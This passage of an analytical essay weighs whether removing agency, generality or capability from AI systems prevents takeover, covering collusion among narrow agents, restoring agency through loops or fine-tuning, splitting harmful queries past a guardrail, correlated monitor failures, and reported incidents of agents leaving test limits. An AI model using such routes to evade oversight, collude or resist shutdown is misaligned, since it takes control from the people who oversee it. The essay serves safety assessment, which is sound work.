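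This pathway is an argument about the future of whole societies, and nobody has observed it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, and points out that they all assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Mass unemployment could cause a slump that cuts off investment in AI, or voters could elect a government that restricts AI, and either might halt the process while people could still reverse it.

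*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also argues that handing over decisions isn't yet disempowerment, because people may keep the right to take the decisions back and other ways of getting the work done. But an organisation can have the legal right to switch off an AI system and still find it nearly impossible because nobody on the staff remembers how to do the job. This pathway to disempowerment is therefore no more likely than the loss of those fallbacks.

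*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or event behind it. It places much of the remedy outside the AI, in how society adopts the technology and whether people can still meet their basic needs. If that is right, a developer can't prevent gradual loss of control by changing one model's design. Zero agency therefore rules out takeovers that an AI starts, but not every route to loss of control.

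### No generality

Bengio and colleagues argue for narrowness by proposing a way to train specialist AIs. A safe, non-agentic generalist produces training data on one subject, and developers use the data to train a specialist. If they choose the subject so that the specialist has no expertise in skills such as persuasion and hacking, it "cannot by itself escape human control", even if it is superhuman at its own work. For example, an agent that designs batteries and knows nothing about computer networks or people has no way to escape, however strongly it pursues its goal.

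Making AI narrow should also reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment, perhaps more than removing agency does. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with earlier machines that took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to move into more complex work. Narrow AI would resemble those machines, unless there were so many narrow systems that together they covered almost every job.

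The claim about escape depends on the words "by itself". In the same passage, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that narrow agents with an interest in their own survival might collude if their skills were complementary, or that one might find a way to build more capable versions of itself. A hacking agent could open a network, a trading agent could pay for servers and a marketing agent could reassure the public. Nobody would have to program them to conspire, since cooperating at people's expense would be rational if it made each agent's goal easier to reach.

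A weakness of this argument is that agents can't collude unless they can communicate, recognise useful partners, and share enough understanding to agree on a plan. A battery-design agent that can't represent what a trading agent does can't bargain with it. Narrower agents are less able to organise themselves, so truly narrow ones would probably need an outside coordinator, such as a person or a more general AI.

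A common origin could also help them collude. Bengio and colleagues think collusion may arise naturally among copies of one superintelligent system, because the copies are likely to have the same goals. Specialists that a company makes from a single general model might similarly inherit a shared flaw.

In an invented example, a plan needs four narrow agents, and each has a 10% chance of cooperating. If the chances are independent, all four cooperate 0.01% of the time. If the agents share a flaw that makes either all of them cooperate or none, all four cooperate 10% of the time, which is a thousand times as often. Anyone who relies on narrowness for safety therefore has to know which other agents are running, whether they can communicate and what they have in common. Bengio and colleagues use reasoning about incentives, not an experiment on narrow agents, to argue that such cooperation is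 possible. Their argument is enough to rule out confidently putting the risk from a whole population of such agents at zero, but not enough to estimate the risk.

With weapons, however, a single narrow system can be dangerous. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether language models refuse harmful biological requests, reports that concern has spread from chatbots to specialised models for designing proteins and organisms. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that a drug-discovery AI, run in reverse, produced 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that generate genomes, to design viruses. Sixteen of the designs worked, infecting and killing *E. coli* bacteria. Specialised models like these can be fairly small.

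AI tools that list toxic molecules or design viruses that kill bacteria have almost no generality. The danger in them comes from expertise in one field, so a lack of generality is no reason to think the risk from weapons is zero. A list of toxic molecules isn't itself a weapon, though, and a virus that kills bacteria doesn't threaten people. Someone would still have to make the substance, test it and spread it, and MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists think present safeguards are adequate. A lack of generality is a strong reason to expect zero risk of one system seizing control alone, as long as the system lacks a skill that every plan needs and can't get it from anyone else.

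### Low capability

A system with no capability is harmless, but nobody would build one, so the practical question concerns weak systems. If a weak agent tried to take over, people would be better than it at most of the tasks involved and would switch it off. Numbers, speed and copying might make up some of the difference. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI with good hacking skills could make itself much harder to switch off by spreading copies over many computers. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies can replicate an AI for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success each time it tries. In a thousand independent attempts, it would succeed at least once 63% of the time. But copies of one model aren't independent, because they share the same blind spots. A defence that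 stops one will probably stop most of the others, and the first failure warns the defenders. A weak agent may also be too poor a hacker to spread in the first place. Numbers help most when a plan needs many small successes, such as fraudulent emails that each earn a little money, and least when it has one hard step that defeats every copy. Low capability therefore works as a gate in practice, making takeover very unlikely for as long as people and their defences stay well ahead, but it doesn't reduce the risk to zero.

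### Adding up what remains

The last step is to assign probabilities to the five pathways. All the numbers here are invented, and the totals are calculated as if the pathways were independent.

| Pathway | No restriction | No agency | No generality | Low capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system seizes control | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People use AI to seize control | 1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
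| People hand over control gradually | 2% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Narrow agents collude | 0.2% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Many weak copies act at once | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Total | 8.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Removing any one of the three properties eliminates the risk in the first row, but not the total risk. Two entries even rise. Companies that can't build general systems may deploy many more narrow agents, which creates more opportunities for collusion, and a world limited to weak systems may run far more copies of them.

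The three zeros in the first row deserve different levels of confidence. We can be most confident in the zero for agency, because a system that pursues no goals can't try to seize control. The zero for generality depends on the factual claim that the system lacks a particular skill, which a developer can name and an evaluator can test for. The zero for low capability is a small number rounded down, and the risk grows if defences weaken.

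The ranking of the totals depends entirely on the invented numbers, so it shouldn't guide anyone's choice of design. Low capability comes out best partly because the table leaves out what people would lose by having only weak AI. The table is more reliable for finding where further effort would help. With agency at zero, the remaining 2.0% comes equally from people using AI to seize control and from gradual handover. More work on removing agency can't reduce either risk, but halving the first would lower the total to about 1.5%.

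## Checking that a removed property stays removed

Removing a property from a system lowers the risk only while the property stays removed. In the earlier two-pathway example, with a 5% risk from AI acting on its own initiative and a 1% risk from people directing a passive system, removing agency cut the total from 5.95% to 1%, a reduction of 83%. If there is a 20% chance that somebody restores the system's agency, the AI-initiated pathway contributes 20% of 5%, or 1%. The total is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%, which is a reduction of 67%.

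The table repeats the calculation for other chances of restoration. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance that agency returns | Remaining risk | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 83% |
| 5% | 1.25% | 79% |
| 20% | 1.99% | 67% |
| 50% | 3.48% | 42% |
| 100% | 5.95% | 0% |

The chance of restoration usually grows with time. If it is 5% a year, it reaches 40% after ten years, and removing agency then cuts the risk by only about half. A system that regains agency may also not carry the same 5% risk as one that never lost it. A crude repair might restore only part of the danger. But if people had dropped other safeguards because they believed the system was passive, the risk after restoration could be higher than 5%. If that risk were 10%, a 20% chance of restoration would leave a total risk of 2.98%.

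### Putting a passive model in a loop

The easiest way to restore agency leaves the model unchanged. Scientist AI, the system Bengio and colleagues propose, starts a fresh instance for every query, so nothing carries over from one question to the next. They acknowledge that feeding its answers and new observations back in would turn it into an agent. A program could ask the system what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and ask again. The model would need no memory because the program would keep the record.

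Such a loop can produce behaviour that nobody requested. Suppose the goal is to keep a website online, and the program asks the model what a competent administrator would do on learning that the server will shut down tonight. An accurate answer might be to copy the site to another server. The program would then make the copy, although the model has no goal of preserving anything. Bengio and colleagues accept that asking for plans could bring back such intermediate goals, even though no reward trained the model to have them.

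OpenClaw is free software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. In early 2026, it and its offshoots became some of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever. Their popularity shows that many people will add agency to a model if the software is free. It doesn't show that a loop around a pure predictor would work as well, because most of the models that people connect to OpenClaw have already been trained to use tools.

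A passive model could even recommend the change. If someone asks it for the best plan to cure a disease using a hospital's staff, money and equipment, that equipment includes the model itself, which is unusually useful. The plan that scores best may therefore be one in which the model runs the project. This argument assumes that the model searches for plans and ranks them by their results. A system that only estimates probabilities doesn't do this unless a user or a program makes it. People can easily refuse an open recommendation to hand over control, but it is harder to recognise the same proposal in a plan that has the staff consult the model before every decision.

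### What a model lacks and what its deployment forbids

If a model is passive or narrow only because its operator restricts it, anyone who controls the deployment can lift the restriction in minutes. Restrictions can also fail while they are still in place. In 2026, AI agents at more than one laboratory acted outside the limits of their test environments. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* treats these incidents as part of a longer history of misaligned systems.

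A model that lacks the relevant knowledge is harder to change, and how much harder depends on how its developer removed the knowledge. The best evidence comes from biology. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text that could help with biological weapons out of the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them, or continuing their training, on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps (updates to the model). The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to relearning the knowledge as models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training.

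Tamper-resistant unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model in a way that further training cannot easily reverse. So far, the removal has withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A developer who releases such a model can truthfully say that it fails a test of dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning may restore that knowledge within hours of release.

Filtering is clearly better, but 10,000 steps of training takes relatively little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the longest attack needed roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one high-end AI chip can do in less than a day. The attacker would still have to collect 300 million tokens of relevant text, and even that attack didn't fully restore the filtered knowledge, so full restoration would take more training. This would stop most hobbyists but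 probably not a well-funded laboratory, which may already have the knowledge.

Fine-tuning isn't always necessary, either. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information they hadn't learned if it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Whether filtering keeps a model ignorant in practice therefore depends on its affordances, such as web search.

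| How the developer or operator limits the system | What restores the property |
|---|---|
| No tools or network access | A change of settings |
| No memory or goals in the model | A program that stores both and repeats the query |
| Unlearning after training | Several hundred steps of fine-tuning |
| Filtered training data | More than 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or the missing text in the prompt |

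These experiments concern knowledge of one subject, which is a small part of generality, and they provide little evidence about agency. A developer can filter out papers on dangerous viruses because they are a small share of all text. But most human writing describes or expresses somebody's attempt to achieve something, so filtering out goals would leave very little to train on.

Aguirre says assessors should assume that people will remove any removable guardrail from a model that anyone can download. He would also assume that closed models will spread, unless there is very high assurance that their developers can keep them secure. A removable limit on a downloadable model belongs in the bottom row of the table at the start of this section, where the cut in risk is zero.

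### Joining narrow parts

Generality can return without any change to the parts of a system. A company might own one model that writes code, another that negotiates by email and a third that manages payments. If it adds a program that divides a large job among them and passes the results along, the combined system can do work that none of the models could do alone. Unlike collusion between narrow agents, this happens when a person deliberately joins the parts, probably for a good commercial reason.

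Aguirre recommends building composite systems that combine AI components with ordinary software in ways people can monitor. No component should come close to being general, capable and autonomous at once, and only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. The safety of this design depends on the connections between the parts. If a person reviews what passes from a planning component to a payments component, the composite has little autonomy. A company that replaces the reviewer with an automatic check changes only one connection, but the result is close to the system that Aguirre wants to prohibit. Assessing each component separately would not reveal the change.

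Bengio and colleagues' method of making specialists from a non-agentic generalist has a related weakness. The generalist still exists afterwards, so whoever controls it can make another specialist for whatever skill the first one lacks. Narrowness is more likely to last if the developer restricts access to the generalist as well as the specialists.

### Competitors who add agency

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete passive tools because an agent doesn't have to wait for a person to read and approve each step. He also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to gather and which computations to run will learn more from the same resources.

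Only the claim about waiting is simple to illustrate. If a job has 200 steps and a person needs three minutes to read and carry out each suggestion from a passive model, the job takes ten hours of staff time. A company that puts the same model in a loop saves nearly all of that time, so its competitors have a reason to do the same.

If ten companies sell similar passive systems and each has an independent 20% chance of adding agency, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. If a single agentic system were enough to bring back the whole 5% risk, the remaining risk would be 5.4%, a cut of only 9%. That assumption is pessimistic, since one company's product may do less damage than ten. The companies' choices also probably aren't independent, because the first to add agency puts pressure on the rest. We therefore can't infer much from one developer's promise about how long an industry will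 stay passive.

Aguirre disputes how much the passive companies would lose. He thinks people could get almost everything they want from AI by giving powerful tools to existing scientists, doctors and engineers. This is plausible for work where finding the answer is the slow part, such as predicting a protein's shape. It is less plausible for customer service or software maintenance, where removing the human from each step is much of what the buyer pays for. Agency is most likely to return in such jobs, whatever happens in the laboratory.

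### Properties that rise together

The earlier formulas assume that a developer can set each of the three scores separately. Aguirre warns that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, which suggests that developers can't.

A model that learns to predict all kinds of human writing has to predict people who plan, bargain and conceal things, so it acquires some skill at doing the same. In their 2026 safety proof, Bengio and his colleagues expect training on human feedback to favour outputs that steer people over outputs that only inform them. A developer who only wanted a more helpful model could therefore get a more goal-directed one.

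A measurement of agency is valid only for the version of the model that the evaluator tested. For example, an invented passive system with scores of 0.6 for capability, 0.9 for generality and 0.1 for agency has a product of 0.054. Raising capability to 0.9 should multiply the product by 1.5, but if the same training also raises agency to 0.2, the product triples to 0.162. A developer who measured agency only before the upgrade would unknowingly lose half of the protection that low agency had provided.

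### How Scientist AI is meant to stay passive

Scientist AI is the most detailed attempt to prevent agency from returning. In the 2025 proposal, a world model generates explanations of the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. In the 2026 version, the Predictor makes these estimates. An Explainer can generate intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate, and a layer of ordinary code called the Scaffold controls which answers are released.

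Before training, the data go through a step that LawZero calls contextualization. A web page stating that the Earth is flat enters the data as the fact that a certain person wrote this on a certain date. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that flooding the internet with such pages would then teach the system more about the people who write them, but would not lead it to conclude that the Earth is flat. Text that expresses a goal, such as a threat or a sales pitch, likewise becomes something that the Predictor has to explain, whereas a conventional language model learns to produce more text like it.

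The other safeguard is consequence-invariance, which means that no part of the training may depend on what happens in the world after the system releases a prediction. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of such dependence with a footballer on Brazil's team who wants to forecast a match correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A predictor rewarded for forecasts that came true might also learn to influence the events it forecasts. The Predictor trains only on a fixed set of past data, so influencing the future can't improve its score.

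Bengio and his co-authors use these two conditions to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use, even behind a guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a chosen limit. They argue that serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger on many queries in a coordinated way. If a harm needed 20 particular answers to be wrong in the same direction, and each had an even chance of being wrong that way, a random Predictor would get all 20 wrong about once in a million times. Training could still favour this rare combination if it rewarded the Predictor for the effects of its answers, but consequence-invariance rules such rewards out.

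Bengio and his co-authors prove the bound under assumptions that they argue for but do not prove, including that dangerous Predictors are rare at the start of training. They specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They also measure danger by the best prediction that the available data support, so the Predictor could miss a hazard that the data don't reveal, and the proof wouldn't rule that out. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. Until someone runs them on large models, the proof justifies funding the design but not exempting a product.

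Even if the proof holds completely, it covers only the Predictor that comes out of the original training. Someone who obtained the model could train it further with rewards for results, and consequence-invariance would no longer apply. The proof also doesn't cover agentic systems that run a loop around the Predictor, which LawZero is itself researching. LawZero plans to put any agency in the Scaffold, where people can read the code and the Predictor can check proposed actions. This is an advantage over agency hidden in a network's weights, but only if the people running the code want it inspected.

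The first versions may also lack some of these safeguards. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. They want to train the long-term system from scratch because existing models imitate people and may have picked up human-like agency.

A pure predictor can still influence events. Suppose a trusted system forecasts whether a bank will fail this week. If it announces 90%, depositors may withdraw their money and the bank may fail. If it announces 2%, the bank may survive. Either forecast could prove accurate, so by choosing between them the system would in effect choose what happens. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking how likely the failure is if nobody sees the forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues have a related method, which asks about the outcome under several possible announcements, but they say that evaluating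 such hypothetical cases accurately is an open problem.

### Scientist AI as its own guardrail

Bengio and colleagues would also use the second instance of Scientist AI that blocks harmful answers to address the problem of wrapping. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will. Before releasing this number, the system estimates how likely the release is to cause harm, compared with giving no answer. The chance of harm after release is 30%, which is far too high, so the user gets no prediction.

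This check is more useful than a list of banned topics because it can detect a harmful use of an innocent-looking fact. Much of the protection also depends on it. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might need only two restrictions on its users: they could ask only about facts, and they couldn't ask how an agent would behave. The toxin question is already about a fact, so the first restriction wouldn't block it. A user who wanted a recipe with five steps and ten options for each could ask how likely each option was to work. If the best option for each step didn't depend on the other steps, the user could find the best of 100,000 recipes with 50 questions, none of them about how an agent would behave.

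The guardrail might not stop this if it assesses each answer separately. Suppose each answer adds a 0.4% chance of harm, and the system withholds an answer only above 0.5%. It would release all 50 answers, although together they would add about an 18% chance of harm if the chances were independent. Starting afresh with each query makes the Predictor less like an agent, but it also means that the guardrail won't connect the questions unless the Scaffold keeps a record of them. A careful operator could keep that record and have the guardrail assess the whole series, though a determined user could still spread the questions over several accounts.

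Bengio and colleagues also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks. Two instances of the same model meet that requirement, but they may share the same errors. The check protects only people who use the system through the Scaffold, and anyone who steals the model can run the Predictor without it.

### What a modest modification should include

Aguirre's test for a passive system accounts for restoration through its condition about modest modification, which makes it a better standard than testing a product as sold. But putting a loop around a model is surely a modest modification, and it gives some agency to any general model that can accurately describe the next step of a plan. Many systems that their developers call passive would therefore fail the test.

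Aguirre suggests two systems that might pass. One, which he calls "myopic", is trained to have a weak ability to plan. The other is an oracle that avoids questions about what to do. This oracle would have to recognise such questions when they are rephrased as questions of fact, which is the same difficulty that the toxin recipe raises.

Weak planning would be harder to undo with a loop, a program that queries the model repeatedly. If the model has no grasp of long-term plans, the loop will produce a series of reasonable next steps that may lead nowhere. Fornasiere and colleagues also use the word "myopic", but they mean training that rewards only the accuracy of the present answer. Their system could be excellent at describing long plans without any tendency to carry them out, so a loop could still use that skill. A developer who calls a model myopic should specify whether they mean that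 it plans poorly or that it was trained this way.

Weak planning is also an incomplete safeguard, because a person or a stronger model can write the long plan and have the weak planner carry out the steps. Because weak planning makes the model less useful for research and management, competitors have a reason to restore the ability.

Applying the test requires putting a number on "modest". An evaluator could give two engineers a week, a fixed computing budget and any publicly available agent software, and see how much of the missing property they can restore. The budget should grow with the harm that restoration would make possible, and the evaluator should repeat the test when better software appears. A failed attempt would provide some evidence about the 20% in the opening example, which is otherwise a guess, but it wouldn't prove that nobody can restore the property.

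For any claim that a property is missing, an assessor can keep a short checklist:

- Who could restore it? The list should include users, the operator, the developer's own product team and, if the model is downloadable or somebody might steal it, people whom the developer will never meet.
- What would it cost them? The answer should cover computing, skill and missing data, and compare the total with what they would gain.
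- How would anyone notice? An operator can look for loops and linked questions in the logs of a hosted model, but nobody sees what happens to a downloaded copy. If restoration is cheap and would go unnoticed, the assessor should use the risk of a system that has the property.

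## Counting the removal as one layer of defence in depth

Leaving a property out can't guarantee safety, because people can restore it and some pathways to harm never required it. One can still make the weaker claim that removing a property makes harm less likely and gives people more time, while other protections deal with the danger that remains. Anyone who makes this claim doesn't have to show that the risk is zero, but does have to show that the removal adds something to existing protections and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

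### Where the idea comes from

*Defence in depth* means protection by several imperfect layers, arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Nuclear engineers, for example, try to make a power plant very reliable in normal operation, but they also install instruments to detect faults and prepare for emergencies. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

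Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast defence in depth with the search for one extremely dependable safety technique. They doubt that any single technique could be dependable enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. In their example, one technique fails 1% of the time, and ten others each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together in one case in ten billion. If they all fail in the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, and the single technique is ten times safer.

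The 2026 Singapore Consensus organises its research agenda around defence in depth. Its pillars are risk assessment, development, control after deployment, and societal resilience. Limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence is one of many topics in the development pillar, so the Consensus treats it as part of one layer.

The 2025 edition had only the first three pillars. The contributors added societal resilience as a fourth because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that trying to prevent harm was not enough. Resilience includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing vulnerable software quickly, and pooling incident reports as rival aircraft makers do. It matters most for models that anyone can download, since users can remove the developer's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. DNA screening, for example, still works against a person whose model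 has no safeguards left.

### Three layers and a shared cause

Suppose somebody tries to seize control using a system that is meant to be passive. The removal fails 20% of the time, as in the previous section, monitoring misses 10% of attempts, and emergency response fails to contain 10%. All three figures are invented. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail in 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2%, of attempts.

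Now suppose that in 5% of attempts, one event defeats all three layers. For example, thieves might copy the model and run it on their own computers. They could restore its agency by putting it in a loop, and the developer could neither monitor the copy nor switch it off. The chance that every layer fails becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.002, or 5.19%. That is about 26 times the 0.2% chance without the shared cause, which accounts for 96% of the new total.

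This is a *common-cause failure*. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators. The plant had many generators, but the same wave could reach most of them.

A shared cause also changes how much the removal is worth. The table compares the chance that an attempt succeeds with and without it.

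| Shared cause | Without the removal | With the removal | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.2% | 80% |
| Defeats all three layers | 5.95% | 5.19% | 13% |
| Defeats only monitoring and response | 5.95% | 1.19% | 80% |

The removal has the same 20% failure rate in every row. The risk reduction it provides falls from 80% to 13% only when the event that defeats the other layers also defeats the removal. A developer who wants credit for the removal therefore needs evidence about how often it fails and which causes of failure it shares with the other layers.

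Reliability engineers often represent shared causes with the *beta-factor model*. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes beta as the probability, once a common cause is involved, that it takes out the other channels too. In the simplest version, beta is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its backups. For two identical layers that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is roughly

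β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]².

With *p* at 10%, this gives a risk of 1% when beta is zero. Even a small overlap, with beta at 0.1, nearly doubles that to 1.8%, and a beta of 0.5 raises it to 5.25%.

The three-layer example added the shared cause to each layer's own failure rate, while the beta-factor model includes it in that rate. If monitoring's total failure rate is 10%, and the shared cause accounts for 5 of those percentage points, monitoring has a beta of 0.5. Emergency response also has a beta of 0.5, and the removed property, which fails 20% of the time, has a beta of 0.25. The chance that all three fail is then 5.04%, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

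The arithmetic also shows where further effort would help. Each row of the next table makes one change to the original example.

| Change | Chance that all layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 5.19% |
| Halve each layer's own failure rate | 5.02% |
| Add a layer that fails 10% of the time and has the same weakness | 5.02% |
| Add a layer that fails half the time but lacks the weakness | 2.60% |
| Cut the shared cause from 5% to 1% | 1.20% |

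An unreliable layer that lacks the weakness the other layers share adds far more protection than a reliable layer that has it. Dung and Mai likewise think research funders should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often.

### How often supposedly separate layers fail together

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently, so that a majority vote among them could correct individual errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in the 1980s. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. AI systems have shown the same pattern. The paper cites an experiment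 with twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five models' programs achieved less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have given.

Buying the layers from different companies doesn't solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three developers' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

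Yang measured the effect on layers meant to stop an AI agent's dangerous actions. Two language models, acting as judges, each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a beta of about 0.46. Pairing a judge with fixed rules that flagged suspicious patterns in each action's text worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

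Improving a layer's own score may also leave the overall defence no better. When Yang added more rules, the rule layer missed a fifth fewer actions, but the added rules caught nothing that had got past three judges together. All these results come from a fixed collection of actions, with no attacker adapting to the defences. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. The rules also missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a collection from an unfamiliar field.

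This evidence is fairly encouraging for removing a property. A missing skill or goal doesn't judge anything, so it has no particular reason to fail on the same cases as an AI monitor. In that respect it is more like the fixed rules than a second judge. But the removal and the monitor could still fail together for other reasons, such as an attack, a theft or a more powerful model.

### What fails together with a removed property

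Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques that developers can most easily add to today's models shared nearly all their weaknesses, because they rely on the same way of training. Scientist AI had a very different set of weaknesses. The table compares it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer.

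| Condition | Could defeat human feedback | Could defeat Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | No | Yes |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Yes | Yes |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Yes | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Unclear |
| Training on one narrow bad habit spreads bad behaviour widely | Yes | No |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Yes | No |
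| Good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations | Yes | No |

The growth of capability is the only condition that appears to clearly threaten both, but even this is not settled. Dung and Mai argue that capability could defeat Scientist AI, but they mark the point as unclear in their summary table. They worry that agency might emerge almost inevitably in a sufficiently capable system, and that a superintelligent chatbot without agency might still manipulate people into giving it tools, or help someone who meant harm.

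These are judgements based on argument, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They also left out monitoring and governance, so they didn't assess the other two layers in the three-layer example. There are separate reasons to think capability weakens those layers too. Some models can already tell when people are testing them, which makes a clean test result less informative. A faster and more skilled system leaves people less time to respond. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as they improve. Harder questions explained only a little of that trend.

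Capability can make the layers fail together even without a single event that disables them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three layers fail 20%, 10% and 10% of the time against a weaker model, and 40%, 30% and 30% of the time against a stronger one. If the layers fail independently for a given model, all three fail in 0.2% of attempts with the weaker model and 3.6% with the stronger one. If each model accounts for half of all attempts, the average is 1.9%. An assessor who averaged each layer's failure rate and then multiplied would get 30% × 20% × 20%, or 1.2%. This estimate is too low because it ignores that all three layers fail more often with the stronger model.

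More capable AI can also improve the defences, for instance by finding software flaws before an attacker does. Whether it helps or hurts overall depends on who gets it first and how quickly people act on what it finds. Since an assessor can't settle this once and for all, a sensible rule is to remeasure all the layers together at each large gain in capability. Testing each layer separately would miss the correlation between them.

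Other shared causes of failure are more ordinary. One company may own the model, choose its limits, run the monitors and decide when to shut it down, so the same deadline could weaken all four. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that recovery plans may depend on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace. It also recommends that approvals for more consequential actions share fewer weaknesses, which is a better standard than requiring more approvals.

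### When a reduction is not enough

A large reduction in risk may still be inadequate if the harm is irreversible and the exposure repeats. Suppose each of 1,000 AI systems has an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a takeover. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep the yearly total to 1%, each system's risk would have to be about 1 in 100,000. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

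Suppose the 0.1% is the risk after removing a property, and it would otherwise have been 0.5%. The removal has cut each system's risk by 80%. But without it, the chance of at least one takeover in a year would have been 99%, so the removal has cut the risk for the world as a whole by only about a third. Its main benefit is more time. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, there is an even chance of a takeover within about seven weeks without the removal, and within about eight months with it. The world still isn't safe, but the extra time is valuable if people use it to build something better.

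Although correlation among the layers around one system makes total failure more likely, correlation among many systems that each have the same risk makes at least one failure less likely, because the failures bunch together. If all 1,000 systems always failed together or not at all, the yearly chance of a takeover would be 0.1% instead of 63%. Real systems probably lie in between, since many of them run on the same few models. But bunched failures would be harder to contain, because a thousand systems would go wrong at once.

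People can tolerate repeated failures in most technologies because they learn from them. Investigators find out why an aircraft crashed, and airlines fix the fault in the rest of the fleet. Nobody could make such a correction after a completed AI takeover, so the same 0.1% chance of failure might be acceptable for a system whose worst failure is a deleted database but not for one that could help to end human control.

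Whether a failure is irreversible depends partly on preparation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who calls a loss permanent must explain why every realistic way to recover would remain blocked. Independent communications, trained people and the legal right to take back decisions can keep recovery possible. A society that maintains them can tolerate a somewhat higher chance of temporarily losing control, which is another argument for the fourth Singapore pillar.

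### When it is enough

A partial measure can be good enough if the other layers are strong and don't share its weaknesses. If monitoring and emergency response each failed 1% of the time, independently of each other and of the removal, all three layers would fail together in 0.002% of attempts. A passive model that runs only on its developer's servers, for a few known customers, might come closer to this than one that anybody can download, because the developer can watch how customers use it and turn it off. A theft would defeat all three layers at once.

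The period also matters. The table assumes one serious attempt a year and uses the two results from the three-layer example.

| Period | Independent layers | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.4% | 10% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23% |
| 20 years | 3.9% | 66% |

A government might accept 0.4% for a two-year project to develop better safeguards, but it would have little reason to accept 10%. Even a short deadline therefore helps only if the shared causes are rare and something better is ready at the end. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, so that developers can switch to them if, say, their models begin to resist shutdown. Even a company that sells agents today could keep a passive design in reserve.

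A decision may require only a comparison. If a hospital will certainly use either a passive system or a full agent, the passive one doesn't have to be safe in absolute terms to be the better choice. Even the 13% cut in the earlier table would be worth having if the drawbacks were small enough. But this argument holds only if there are no other options and the choice doesn't affect how many systems people deploy. If a design has a fifth of the risk but its good reputation leads to five times as many installations, the expected number of failures stays the same.

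### Objections to settling for a layer

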